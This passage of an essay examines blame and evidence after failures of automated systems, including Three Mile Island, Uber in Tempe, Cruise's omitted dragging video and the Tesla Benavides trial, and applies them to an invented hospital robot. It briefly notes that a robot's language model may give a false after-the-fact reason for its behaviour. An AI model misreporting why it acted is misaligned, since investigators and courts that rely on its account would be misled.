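People usually find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. The human takes the moral and legal blame for a failure they had limited control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the tank. A misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. Elish argues that the headlines left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with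 a clogged pipe. She does not deny that the operators made the accident worse.

At the hospital, the technician is the easiest person to blame. He works in the building, staff know him, and his login appears next to the higher speed setting. The supplier's entry for the same night may list only "update service" as the actor. The record is accurate, but it makes the technician much easier to blame than the supplier's managers, whose decision mattered at least as much. More logging that tracks only local staff would make the problem worse. It would help to record the supplier's decisions in the same detail, including who approved the weights, what they tested and what they told the hospital.

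Even then, the nearest person may deserve some of the blame. Elish's argument is a reason to check how much control people had, but it doesn't show that they had none.

### The robot as a witness

If a close pass injured someone, a lawyer might want to use the robot's statement in court. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues explain in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that a robot cannot testify, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. A court might still accept its words as evidence, as another way of presenting the robot's stored data. The judge would then have to decide how reliable those words are.

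Treating a robot's statement as a report of stored data works best when the robot reads its answers from a log. "I received an update last night" would then refer to the entry made at 02:04, which the court could examine. If a language model produced the sentence without access to the log, the sentence would not report stored data. A nurse's testimony that she heard it would prove that the robot said it, but not that the update happened.

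Salvini and colleagues also warn that an explanation written after the event may misrepresent the robot's actual decision. A lawyer can cross-examine a human witness but needs an expert on the particular model to challenge a robot's account. This is expensive, and the people who know the model best may work for the manufacturer being sued. Judges who know little about AI may also trust a machine more than a person, since they know that people lie and misremember. Salvini and colleagues therefore want investigators always to have the raw data and not to base a case on the robot's account alone.

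Another difficulty is that nobody designed the robot's speech to serve as evidence. Salvini and colleagues cite the worry that carmakers could reduce their own liability by setting drowsiness alarms to go off at the slightest sign. A robot's manufacturer could similarly teach it to mention other companies' updates but not the manufacturer's own. Human witnesses distort events differently, because they tend to describe robots in terms of moods and intentions. A nurse who testifies that the robot "was impatient" has interpreted its speed and distance, and an investigator should ask her what she saw.

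English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not, which makes computer evidence harder to challenge. A 1984 Act had required proof of proper working in criminal cases, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. The Post Office scandal showed how dangerous the presumption can be. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, many of them based on figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice sought evidence on reforming the rule for criminal cases.

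For the hospital robot, the presumption could support the log entry that records the installation. Extending it to the robot's claim that the update changed its behaviour would be a mistake, because a language model can work exactly as its makers intended and still give a false reason.

A robot's explanation may also shift blame before anyone has checked it. In a 2006 experiment prompted by observations of a hospital delivery robot, Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People blamed the robot more when it was more autonomous, and blamed themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, but did not blame the robot any less.

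That experiment did not test a software update as an excuse. To do so, researchers could show people the same close pass and have the robot give no reason, admit an error or mention an update. They would have to ask how much people blame the supplier, the hospital and the technician as well as the robot, because an excuse that reduces blame for the robot may shift it to someone else.

### Uber in Tempe

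On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber held the driving system's data and gave it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents.

According to the Board's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path properly. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent false alarms, so the warning sounded with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was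 driving.

The police obtained separate records from the streaming service Hulu, which showed that a television programme had been playing on Vasquez's phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

The logs made Uber's design decisions public, but in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case fits Elish's account quite well, though not perfectly, since Vasquez's job included watching the road, which was within her control. It is also a reason not to expect too much from a good log, since investigators knew almost to the tenth of a second what the software had done, and prosecutors still charged only the person in the car.

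### Cruise in San Francisco

The robotaxi company Cruise got into trouble over what it disclosed about a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over.

Cruise had the video and had seen the dragging by the time its staff met regulators the next day. A law firm hired by Cruise to review its conduct found that the staff had played the video, or tried to, over a poor internet connection. They intended the video to show the dragging, so they did not mention it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it obtained the full video only after asking for it.

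The footage changed the regulators' view of both the car and the company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000.

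An account can mislead without anyone tampering with the log. Cruise's staff left out the most important fact, even though everything they said about the first collision could be true. The hospital robot's sentence has the same weakness, because it mentions an update but not the technician's speed setting. An investigator who accepts a summary from a company or a robot depends on whoever decided what to leave out.

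### The Benavides case against Tesla

In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs had to recover the data themselves. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot's limit, and was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction at about 100 km/h. It hit a parked car, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

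Within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek, the car packed its video and other data into a "collision snapshot" and sent it to Tesla. It then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes the years of searching that followed. A police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted. Tesla said that it could not find the snapshot, although a document from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) describes an index that Tesla can search by Autopilot computer ID or by trip. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably deleted the copy in the central database. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

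In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' technical expert explained that this would start automatic processes, possibly including a software update, that could damage the snapshot. Instead, a hacker working for the plaintiffs examined an exact copy of the unit's memory and found the key data within minutes. Restarting a hospital robot or rolling back its software before copying its memory could destroy evidence in the same way.

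The recovered data showed that the car had detected the parked vehicle from about 52 m and a pedestrian from about 35 m. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car neither warned McGee of the obstacles nor applied its emergency brakes. At 100 km/h, a car covers 52 m in less than two seconds, so even an immediate warning would have left him little time. But McGee accepted that, if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 300 m, about 11 seconds away. The data ruled out the possibility that the sensors had missed the couple, but both sides could still use it. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him.

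Other records showed what Tesla knew about McGee's driving. In three months, the car had penalised him 23 times for inattention. He often parked briefly and then resumed using Autopilot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida notes that Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. Such records matter in deciding responsibility because a company that has logged a danger cannot easily claim it was unforeseeable.

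In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The snapshot's effect on the verdict is hard to tell, because the jurors saw the data but also heard about the struggle to get them. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that this dispute had probably influenced the verdict significantly. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering them.

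The judge upheld the verdict in early 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). But Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that in November 2026 Tesla was asking a federal appeals court to overturn it, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash.

### The hospital's four parties

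In the invented hospital, the new weights and the higher speed setting caused the close passes together, but the people behind them did not have the same control or knowledge:

| Party | What it controlled | What it has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Training data, tests and release of the weights | Mixing in warehouse recordings; releasing weights without measuring passing distance at all permitted speeds |
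| Manufacturer | Safety controller, permitted speeds, service screen | A controller that allowed passes at 0.4 m; a speed range that nobody had to retest after an update |
| Hospital | Contract, use of the robot, response to complaints | Agreeing to overnight updates without notice; any delay in acting on staff reports |
| Technician | The speed setting | Whether he followed his instructions, stayed within the permitted range and recorded the change |

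The supplier could truthfully say that its weights did almost no harm at the old speed. This is a poor defence if the manufacturer's documents allowed 1.4 m/s, because the supplier should have expected some customers to use that speed. The defence improves if the supplier had told the manufacturer that it had tested the weights only up to 1.0 m/s. The manufacturer would then have had to lower the limit or block the update on faster robots. It knew that the weights would change and which speeds the service screen accepted, so it was well placed to foresee the combination.

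The technician knew about the speed setting but not about the weights that had arrived half an hour earlier. If 1.4 m/s was within the permitted range and his employer had asked for it, he is responsible for little beyond recording the change accurately. If he exceeded the range on his own initiative, he answers to his employer, and his employer answers to the hospital. The manufacturer would still have to explain why the screen accepted the value.

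The hospital could not have discovered the warehouse recordings, but it chose to run the robot among patients, and its responsibility grows with every day it keeps the robot in service after the first complaint. The nurse is not responsible, because her remark to "hurry" made no measurable difference in the tests, and nobody had told her that the robot might store a casual remark as a rule.

Since the passes hurt nobody, the four parties mainly owe the staff an explanation and a correction. If a pass had broken a nurse's wrist, the supplier, the manufacturer and the hospital might also have to share the cost of compensation. The experiment shows that both changes mattered, but not what share each party should pay, which also depends on what each knew, promised and could have prevented.

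### If the update record is missing

Suppose the supplier's entry is missing but the technician's has survived. Staff would know only about the technician's change that night, and undoing it would remove most of the close passes, so he would look solely responsible. If only his entry were missing, the supplier would look solely responsible instead.

The data recorder might still show the missing change through a different model identifier or a higher speed in the motor data. But the hospital would not know who had approved either change or which tests they had relied on, so it could establish a cause but not judge anyone's decision. If the old weights were also gone, nobody could run the comparison.

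Without an update record, the robot's statement might be the only sign that anyone had changed anything. It would lead most listeners to suspect the manufacturer rather than the technician or the hospital. The statement would be a bad basis for blaming the manufacturer, particularly if the robot would have given the same answer without an update.

The supplier, the manufacturer and the hospital can each fairly be asked why the record is missing, even if nobody ever finds out which change brought the robot to 0.4 m. The supplier could have recorded its release, the manufacturer could have built a service screen that logs every change, and the hospital could have refused to accept a robot without one. Matthias's argument does little to excuse them, because keeping a record does not require anyone to predict what a neural network will do.
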